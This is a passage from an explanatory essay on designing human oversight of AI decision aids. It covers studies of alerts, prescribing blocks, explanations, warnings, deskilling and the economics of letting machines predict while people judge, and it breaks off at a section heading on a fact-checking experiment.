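A ratio of 2.82 means that someone who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases would do so in about 55%. The ratios for the biased model's flags were close to 1, so those flags had little or no influence.

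The flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Non-experts did not significantly follow its flags, and clinicians followed them less than they followed its instructions. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags and ignore the biased model's, which is the selective response a reviewer needs. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended the police too often for clinicians to find it reasonable.

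The experiment measured bias and had no right answers, so it can't show whether people with flags made better decisions overall. If a model could tell which callers were dangerous, that information would be wasted if people ignored its flags. The groups also differed slightly in more than wording. Participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation for every call, while in the flag groups no flag meant advice to send medical help. Some of the instructions' extra influence may have come from making every recommendation explicit.

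An instruction to call the police also settles how much risk justifies the call, which a flag leaves open. That is a value judgement, because police can endanger a patient who isn't violent, and a violent patient can endanger a medical crew. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that any system that recommends an action has to presuppose judgements of this kind. It adds that descriptive systems aren't fully neutral either. For example, someone has to choose how much risk is enough to raise a flag for violence.

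### Blocking a dangerous prescription

The best-known trial of a block tested it on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. In August 2006, researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals into two groups (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). If someone in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the system blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

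The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because prescribers could get around it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering in the window that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia. In the second group, pharmacists continued to phone prescribers about the risk.

Prescribers in the first group gave up the order after 57% of 194 blocks, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes. Prescribers in the second group gave up 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered a block. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made prescribers 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of orders re-entered fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%.

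The ten-minute limit probably makes the block look more effective than it was, because a prescriber who changed the order after a later call from the pharmacist would not have counted. The trial also had no group with an ordinary pop-up, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from interrupting prescribers and how much from refusing the order. Even with this forceful design, the response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

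The researchers checked every month for harm. They found four patients in the first group whose treatment had suffered because of the block:

- one waited three days for the antibiotic;
- one, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment;
- two had their warfarin delayed, one for a day and the other for three days.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the second group the block.

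Four patients is a large share of the 52 involved in the blocks, although their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. Nobody counted how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm. The board may have been right to stop the trial, but it had to decide without that count.

Gentler alerts can improve prescribing despite high override rates, because an alert that doctors override four times in five can still improve the fifth prescription. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, mostly of interrupting alerts, and almost all reported better prescribing. But most of these studies measured what doctors ordered, and orders that are better by the alert's standard don't always help patients. In one study, an alert designed to shorten courses of preventive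 antibiotics in heart surgery was followed by a rise in surgical infections.

### Slowing agreement down

To reduce the risk that people will accept a wrong suggestion, a designer can make agreement slower. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the answer while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the answer only if they clicked a button.

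The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some participants had no AI, and others saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the three slower designs than when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Even with the slower designs, they still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone.

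Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike a safeguard can work around it or pressure their employer to remove it. The designs were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition". Some people will simply wait out a delay instead of using it to think.

A 30-second wait on each scan adds 50 minutes to a list of 100. Requiring the reviewer to decide first can add even more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help. If a hospital bought the software to read scans faster, this design removes most of the reason for using it.

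Deciding first gives reviewers an independent answer to compare with the machine's, but they may still abandon it when it is right. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells answered first, and they still gave up some correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones. Deciding first may also make people keep a wrong answer when the machine is right. Where the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer, a design that makes reviewers more confident in their own answers could therefore do harm.

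### Whether explanations help

Another common remedy is to show people why the machine reached its answer, so that they can reject answers based on bad reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

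Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations did show that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Explanations give clinicians more to check, and a clinician who doesn't check the prediction may not check the explanation either.

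Other results from medicine are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it included only cases where the advice was correct, so a design that persuaded people to accept all advice would also do well in that test.

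Explanations might even make people follow wrong advice more often. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They set the AI to be right only half the time, no better than guessing. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer.

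People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both beliefs were associated with following more wrong advice. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people spot errors while also making them more inclined to defer.

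This account is plausible, but the researchers randomized only whether people saw explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task, and people who had followed the AI may have described it more favourably to justify doing so. The direct comparison is much weaker, with a correlation of only 0.105 between seeing explanations and the number of correct answers that people changed to wrong ones. That is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that explanations did harm and no evidence that they helped.

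It does show again that an initial decision gives little protection. Across both groups, participants abandoned an average of one correct answer for the AI's wrong one and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers with its help. After consulting the AI, they had an average of 0.4 fewer correct answers out of 12.

### Whether warnings help

A simpler remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested this in three experiments. Participants judged whether each of 60 images of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. An AI label above each image suggested an answer. It was wrong on all ten images with one mix of cells, and right on the other 50.

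The first experiment varied the information that 175 students got at the start. Those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong later misclassified 13% of the images where it was wrong. The rate was 20% among those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 29% among those who got no figure. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, though Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the success rate.

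A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes seemed to work in the second experiment, which had 198 participants. Those who saw the warning misclassified about 17% of the images that the AI got wrong, while those who didn't see it misclassified about 30%. In the third experiment, which had 243 participants, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. It also included a group that worked without the AI. The table shows how often each group misclassified the mix of cells that the AI got wrong.

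| Group | While the AI was giving advice | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Warned users made eight times as many errors on these images as people who had no AI. The warning may have helped more after the AI was turned off, when the warned group no longer differed significantly from the unaided group but the unwarned group still made more errors.

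The AI did help with one of the other mixes, on which unaided people made more mistakes. But over all 60 images, both groups with AI averaged nearly four errors and the unaided group about two. Unaided people were right about 97% of the time and the AI 83%, so users would have done best to ignore the AI. Users who were warned that AI can make mistakes weren't told that they would do better alone. They also saw the warning only once, at the start, whereas the AI's suggestion appeared above every image.

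### Choosing force for the error at hand

How hard an interface should push, and in what way, depends on the mistakes people make without it. If they fail to notice a problem, an interruption can help, provided that it is rare and usually right, and it doesn't need to tell them what to do. If they notice suggestions but accept them too easily, the interface should put less pressure on them to agree, because making a wrong suggestion more prominent would only lead more people to accept it. The interface can describe what the machine found instead of recommending an action, or ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the machine's.

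Strong pressure to agree suits the opposite problem, in which people reject predictions that are usually better than their own judgement. A default can be enough, and it leaves the reviewer free to choose something else. A block makes sense only when almost nobody has a good reason to override it. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

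Suppose a hospital replaces a gentle alert with a more forceful one. The average benefit per alert is:

v·A·B − (1 − v)·W·C

Here v is the share of alerts that are true. A is the increase in the share of true alerts that people obey, and W is the increase in the share of false alerts that they obey. B is the harm avoided by obeying a true alert, and C is the harm done by obeying a false one. More force is worthwhile only if the first term is larger than the second.

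The warfarin block is a hard case because it can both prevent and cause a lot of harm. Imagine 1,000 orders for the antibiotic in patients on warfarin. Another antibiotic would work for 900 of these patients, but the other 100 urgently need this one. A gentle alert stops 15% of the avoidable orders and none of the urgent ones, while a block stops 60% of both. Replacing the alert with the block prevents another 405 dangerous combinations but delays 60 urgent treatments. The block is therefore better overall unless the average delay is more than 6.75 times as harmful as the average avoidable combination.

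In a ward where half the patients urgently need the antibiotic, the same change prevents 225 dangerous combinations and delays 300 urgent treatments. The block does more good than harm there only if a delay is less than three-quarters as harmful as an avoidable combination. The software recognises the two drugs correctly in both wards, but the doctor knows how urgently the patient needs the antibiotic.

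Adding an exception for urgent cases may not solve this, since the Pennsylvania block already had one. Prescribers could bypass the block without a phone call by giving pneumonia prevention as their reason, but they did so only seven times. One of the four patients harmed was critically ill and should have received the antibiotic preventively. Making the exception easier to use might have helped that patient, but it would also have made it easier for hurried prescribers to order the dangerous combination.

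## The argument that machines should predict and people should judge

The warfarin example suggests a division of work in which the machine estimates what is likely to happen and a person decides how much each outcome matters. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, use this distinction in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) to explain which workers gain from AI. They developed it into a formal argument in earlier papers.

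Many organisations ask reviewers to check the machine's probabilities, which people often do badly. If the argument is right, these organisations should instead ask reviewers to judge how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

### The threshold rule

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action always yields a payoff of S. The risky one yields R in a good state of the world and r in a bad one, where R > S > r. In one of the paper's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. Refusing is roughly the safe action, and approving is the risky one.

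If p is the probability of the good state, the risky action is better on average when:

pR + (1 − p)r > S

Subtracting S from both sides and rearranging gives:

p(R − S) > (1 − p)(S − r)

Call R − S the benefit of acting rightly, B, and S − r the cost of acting wrongly, C. The condition becomes pB > (1 − p)C, so the rule is to act when:

p > C/(B + C)

The machine supplies p, and the person supplies B and C. The rule depends only on the difference between the two actions in each state, so it also works when the "safe" action has risks of its own. For example, a bank that refuses a genuine payment may lose the customer, which makes B larger.

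Suppose a program reports a one-in-three chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant. For a healthy patient, the benefit of finding a cancer early might be rated 9 and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy 1. The doctor should then take a biopsy if the chance of cancer is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, which it is. For a very frail patient who could not tolerate cancer treatment, these values might be reversed. The threshold would then be 90%, and the doctor should not take a biopsy. The same prediction leads to different correct decisions for the two patients.

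### Why judgement takes work

Economic models of decisions usually treat the payoffs as known. In an example from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella knows how useful it would be at any given level of rain and is unsure only about the rain. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, however, people have to work out the payoffs by thinking, which takes time and may not succeed.

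A hypothetical doctor is choosing between an operation and a drug that is always worth 6. The patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. In either condition, the operation is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to this patient, depending on what the patient wants from life afterwards. The doctor can use a prediction to find out which condition the patient has, and judgement, which here includes a long conversation with the patient, to find out what the operation would be worth.

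| What the doctor finds out | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Give the drug | 6 |
| The condition only | Give the drug | 6 |
| The operation's worth in both conditions | Operate only if it is worth 10 in both | 7 |
| The condition, and the operation's worth in it | Operate if it is worth 10 | 8 |

In this example, the prediction is useless by itself, because a doctor who knows the condition but not what the operation would be worth still expects an average of 5 from operating and so gives the drug. Judgement adds one point without the prediction and two with it, so economists would call the two complements.

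The table assumes that judgement takes no time. If each day of deliberation reduces the value of treatment by a tenth, deliberating is worthwhile only if each day has at least a 23% chance of settling the question. If the chance is lower, the doctor's best choice is to give the drug at once, even with a perfect prediction.

### When better prediction makes judgement less valuable

The formal results of this work are mixed on whether better prediction makes human judgement more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in an early draft of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, already reported no consistent relationship between the two. Even so, people often summarise the work as good news for human workers, and Agrawal himself says in Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* that as prediction gets cheaper, "the value of human judgment goes up".

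Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) explain why in the later paper of the same title. In that paper, the decision-maker starts with a rough idea of the payoffs, and judgement means noticing something that changes them. It could be a hidden opportunity that makes success worth more than usual, or a hidden cost that makes it worth less.

In this example, the drug is still worth 6, and the operation is worth 10 if the patient's tumour responds to it and 0 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Without a prediction, operating averages 5, so the doctor normally gives the drug. For some patients, though, a successful operation would be worth 5 more, perhaps because they could return to work they love. For others, such as a singer who would lose her voice, it would be worth 5 less. The next table shows how much the doctor gains, on average, by noticing such a patient.

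| What the doctor notices | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden opportunity | 1.5 | 0 |
| A hidden cost | 0 | 0.5 |

Without a prediction, the doctor chooses the drug. Noticing an opportunity raises the average value of operating to 7.5, so the doctor operates instead, while noticing a drawback only confirms the original choice. A perfect prediction reverses this. The doctor operates on everyone whose tumour will respond, so learning that success would be worth even more changes nothing. But learning that the operation would take away a singer's voice reduces its value to 5, so the doctor gives her the drug instead.

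Better prediction therefore favours people who can see a reason to hold back, but not necessarily judgement as a whole. If the doctor is equally good at noticing both kinds of patient, better prediction lowers the total value of judgement in this example from 1.5 to 0.5. In general, Agrawal and colleagues show that for such a person prediction and judgement are complements only if C is more than twice B, meaning that the possible loss from acting is much larger than the possible gain. That condition plausibly holds for many decisions that call for human oversight, but somebody has to check it in each case. Using a newer model, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) conclude more cautiously in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* that tools for thinking may or may not complement judgement, depending on the tool.

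### Decisions that people hand over

The 2018 paper also models a person who has formal authority over more decisions than they can think about properly. The more kinds of decision they monitor, the less likely they are to notice hidden drawbacks in each. They do best to concentrate on the decisions where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction settle the rest. Agrawal and colleagues say that the machine then has "real authority" over the decisions left to it, even though the person keeps formal authority.

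For example, a reviewer might get 100 cases a day, half of them high-stakes and half low-stakes. In each half, five cases have a drawback that only a person could notice. Noticing one is worth 10 in a high-stakes case and 2 in a low-stakes one. If the reviewer examines only the high-stakes cases, they notice 60% of the drawbacks there, for a total of 30. If they examine every case, they have less time for each and notice only 40% of the drawbacks, for a total of 24. They should therefore let the low-stakes cases through unexamined, even though they could have improved some of them.

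In the model, people give up more control as consequential cases become more common, because they need their attention for the growing number of cases where it is most valuable. An organisation that requires a person to approve everything may therefore get real judgement on only a fraction of its decisions. In that case the reviewer may still be doing a good job, but the organisation could not accurately tell the public that a human decides each case.

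### Formulas against experts

The argument for this division of labour assumes that machines predict better than people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. A team led by William Grove later collected 136 such comparisons from psychology and medicine. The experts did significantly worse than the formulas in 46% of the studies, about as well in 48%, and better in 6%, according to McAfee and Brynjolfsson's book *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, as quoted in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018).

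Those comparisons mostly involved formulas far simpler than current AI, so they probably understate what machines can do where data are plentiful. But nearly half the comparisons were ties, which support choosing the cheaper method more than they prove the formula is superior. In almost all the studies where the experts did better, they had more data than the formula.

Bail decisions are a harder test. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared its choices with those of judges. If judges detained people for good reasons that the records don't show, such as a threat made in court, a program trained only on released defendants would wrongly rate those people as safe as similar defendants who were released. To deal with this, the researchers compared lenient judges with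 stricter ones, as Angelova and colleagues did in their later study of overrides.

In the simulations, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite these figures as an example of machines improving human decisions. The same program can support either policy, but somebody still has to decide whether a city should have less crime, fewer people in jail, or some of each.

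These results are simulated and assume that a court would follow the program. In a study by Angelova and colleagues, real judges received an algorithm's recommendations, and most of them made its results worse by overriding it. In a study that Collins describes, purchasing managers predicted better with a statistical model's help than without it, but the model did better still by itself.

Experts who depart from a formula may simply have different values, and the threshold rule offers a way to test this. A doctor who especially fears missing a heart attack should test more patients than other doctors, but should still test those at highest risk first. In work that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that emergency department doctors tested many low-risk patients and left many high-risk ones untested. A single threshold can't explain both patterns. The doctors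 may have known something that justified different thresholds for different patients, but more likely they often predicted the risk badly.

Meehl also described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with good reason, that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no data on broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County likewise had information that the scoring tool lacked when they caught the faulty scores.

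People often think they see a broken leg when there isn't one. Suppose the formula's yes-or-no predictions are right 90% of the time in ordinary cases and always wrong when the leg really is broken. Overriding it for a real broken leg corrects one error. Overriding it for an imaginary one spoils a right answer nine times in ten and corrects an error the other time, an average net loss of 0.8 correct predictions. The reviewer therefore improves accuracy only if more than four in nine of the exceptions they see are real. Most of the bail judges apparently didn't reach their equivalent of that standard, but some did. Machines predict better in many settings, but never letting people correct a prediction would discard some good information.

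### Values already in the machine

The 2018 paper defines judgement as what people use when nobody can describe a decision's goal well enough to code it. On this view, the machine's output is value-neutral, and a person applies values to it afterwards.

Real systems seldom work like that. A program that raises an alert has already compared a probability with a threshold, and the threshold implies values for B and C. For instance, a 20% threshold suits someone who thinks missing a real case is four times as bad as responding to a false one. Ford's engineers made this kind of choice when they decided how confident the car had to be before it braked in an emergency, and the driver never saw the probability.

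Developers also express values when they choose what to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for how ill they would be. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The program could predict costs well and still direct help away from people who needed it. A doctor who saw only the score would have had little chance of noticing this disparity.

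Choosing cost as the target was a judgement in the economists' sense, since it treated spending as the measure of what mattered. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of such substitutes affects decisions and that their model leaves it out. Goldfarb has since said, in Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, that an organisation that chooses an AI vendor delegates its understanding of what matters to that vendor. A reviewer who joins after that can adjust individual decisions but can't easily undo the choice.

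Machines can also learn values from people's decisions. If a doctor keeps refusing a recommended operation for singers, those refusals become data, and a later version of the program may stop recommending it. Agrawal and colleagues describe this process as prediction replacing judgement. They also give some reasons why it may stall:

- rare situations may never produce enough examples;
- people may refuse to share the private information that explains a choice;
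- workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to spoil its training.

Goldfarb adds that people's tastes change, so a machine could learn values that its users no longer hold. But he agrees that machines can in principle learn to predict judgement with enough data. He also says he did not anticipate in 2018 how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Any argument for leaving people the tasks that machines can't yet do needs regular revision.

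People can therefore write judgement down in advance, and designers do so constantly, often without admitting that they are making a value judgement. The reviewer is usually left with the exceptions, such as a patient whose priorities differ from those the threshold assumes. If an organisation wants human values to guide its decisions, who chooses the target and the threshold may matter more than who approves individual cases.

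### Two jobs that affect each other

The advice to let machines predict and people judge belongs to an old tradition of dividing tasks by who does them better. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues, working on air traffic control, published a list of what people and machines each do better. Machines were better at fast, repetitive work, for example, and people at improvising and judgement. Engineers have used such lists ever since to decide which tasks to automate.

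Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that these lists wrongly assume a designer can give one task to a machine without changing the person's other tasks. The person now has to set up the machine, monitor it and interpret its results, and their habits and skills change in response. Dekker and Woods would rather designers ask how people and machines can work together than who should do what.

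Their criticism applies to the threshold rule because the rule works only if the person accepts p, the program's estimate. Suppose the program reports a 30% chance of cancer for the healthy patient, whose biopsy threshold is 10%, when the true rate among such patients is 5%. A doctor who accepts the 30% will wrongly order the biopsy, even with perfect judgement about values. To avoid this, the doctor has to estimate how far to trust the program with this kind of patient, and that estimate is a prediction. The radiologists who counted the same X-ray evidence twice made this kind of error, and better judgement about the value of treatment would not have corrected it.

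The best design for the machine also depends on who will be judging. A designer can often make a program give definite predictions more often by letting it be wrong more often. In the 2018 paper, under certain conditions, this trade becomes worthwhile when the person is better at noticing hidden costs, since that person will sometimes stop the resulting mistakes. In the 2019 chapter, which models judgement differently, Agrawal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that better judgement makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency. Neither model includes the possibility that unreliable predictions worsen the person's response. Research on alarms suggests that they can, which is a reason to distrust advice to give good reviewers a machine that predicts more often but less reliably.

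Even where prediction and judgment can be separated, the same person needn't do both. Agrawal and colleagues list 29 tasks that make up a radiologist's work, of which image-recognition software directly affects only two. They then ask who should set the probability above which a patient has a biopsy. That threshold depends on factors such as the patient's age, history, personality and preferences, and a family doctor or even a social worker may know more about those than a radiologist. If the remaining job is to judge what the patient would want, being good at finding tumours is a poor reason for hospitals to keep radiologists "in the loop", because that is a skill at prediction.

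### What happens to people's own skill

People who rely on a machine's predictions may become worse at making their own. They still need that skill to recognise a bad prediction and to do the work when the machine is unavailable, even though the strict version of the argument implies that losing it is harmless because predicting is no longer their job.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done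 without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI was introduced, so that doctors could get used to the system.

The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of about 28 years' experience.

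Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. Anything else that changed at these clinics that winter could have contributed to the drop.

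The medical importance of the decline is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change.

Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as a risk of deskilling, but three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may have kept the skill but used it less, for example by searching less actively after getting used to an AI that points things out. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Attention could recover within days if a clinic removed the AI, while a lost skill might need retraining. Following the same doctors for some months after the AI's removal would help show which had happened.

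If the effect is real, it could also cause some trials to overstate the benefit of these systems. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In a trial where the same doctors work both with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

Finding a polyp is a prediction in the economists' sense, so the study can't show whether people also lose judgement. They might not, since a doctor who uses AI still talks to patients and sees how treatment affects their lives. But a doctor who has stopped looking closely may miss details that make a patient an exception.

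### What partial automation asks of a driver

Driving might seem to suit having machines predict and people judge. Agrawal and colleagues write in their 2019 chapter that prediction makes automated vehicles possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation. Engineers can write that judgement into the software in advance, and the hard part is working out what situation the car is in.

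That leaves the supervising driver with very little judgement to exercise. When a car is standing still in the lane ahead, everyone agrees that a crash is far worse than braking for nothing. If it is 1,000 times as bad, then under the threshold rule the driver should brake whenever the chance that their own car will fail to stop is above about 0.1%. The San Antonio driver needed to notice the Honda and realise that his car was not going to respond to it, and neither required him to think about what a stranger's life was worth.

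That is a prediction, and an unusually hard one, because the driver has to predict the machine's errors as well as the traffic. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues write that automated driving still needs some human supervision in case a situation arises that the machine has not been suitably trained for. So the person has to take over the predictions the machine is worst at, after watching it handle the easy ones. Long stretches in which nothing goes wrong make this harder, as does a manual like Ford's that leaves out important limits.

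In the more recent *Justified Posteriors* interview, Goldfarb says that judgement is partly about what to do when predictions are imperfect, such as whether to spend more effort checking them. By that account, a driver who decides how closely to watch a car that is nearly always right is exercising judgement. But carmakers have already made that decision by requiring drivers to watch at all times, and a driver who follows the rule still has to notice when the car fails.

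Drivers still make some choices that depend on values, such as how fast to travel and whether to use the automation at all. The driver of the Ford in Philadelphia chose a speed badly, and the car allowed it. A car that kept to the speed limit would take part of that choice away from the driver, and in a work zone at night this would probably do more good than another reminder to watch the road.

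## Sorting cases between machine and person

An organisation can also divide cases between machines and people, instead of splitting each decision into prediction and judgement. Under selective automation, the machine decides the cases it can predict with high confidence, and people decide the rest.

Sorting cases is attractive because a person and a machine working on every case together often do worse than the better of the two would alone.

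### Working together on every case

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. The review expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive value means the combination did better.

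| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks where people choose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks where people create something, such as a text | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |

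On average, people did better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the combination did worse than the AI alone. These averages don't show how often the combination beat both.

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

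Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. The comparison itself may also explain part of the pattern, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People who are better than the AI can keep their own answers and still gain by accepting an occasional good suggestion, but when the AI is better, they have to defer nearly every time just to match it, as in the earlier example where always deferring was the best policy.

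Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

Those experiments mostly used AI systems that are now old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might suggest that the gap was closing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who wrote that review, found little sign of this in a newer one, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

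Only 171 of the newer review's 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results. AI agents did the review's searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the work, but experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

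Some combinations of person and machine do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. All of them also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm.

### Choosing which cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, give a method for deciding which cases to automate. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, and has three steps:

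1. Calibrate the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Call this probability x.
2. Show people x, let them decide, and record how often they are right at each value of x. Call this V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the machine's own accuracy, which is max{x, 1 − x}. At x = 0.9 the machine answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. At x = 0.1 it answers "false" and is also right 90% of the time.

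The machine should decide a case whenever:

V(x) < max{x, 1 − x}

In this hypothetical example, the machine is confident about 100 statements (x = 0.95) and uncertain about another 100 (x = 0.55). The table shows how many each policy gets right.

| Who decides | Confident cases | Uncertain cases | Total right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides all | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| People decide all, after seeing x | 88 | 64 | 152 |
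| The machine decides the confident cases and people the uncertain ones | 95 | 64 | 159 |

When people review predictions made with high confidence, they change some of the machine's right answers to wrong ones. Their own examination of a case helps when confidence is low, because the machine's prediction is then little better than a guess.

A person who could see the machine's probability and weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the machine, because they could always follow it. In this method, automation can therefore improve accuracy only because people make mistakes in using the machine's prediction. Without those mistakes, the only reason to automate would be to save people's time.

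Once researchers have measured V, they can predict the accuracy of any sorting rule without testing it on people. This relies on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The assumption would fail if, for example, the cases the machine found easy were also easy for people, because people would then do better on those cases even without seeing x.

### The fact-checking experiment

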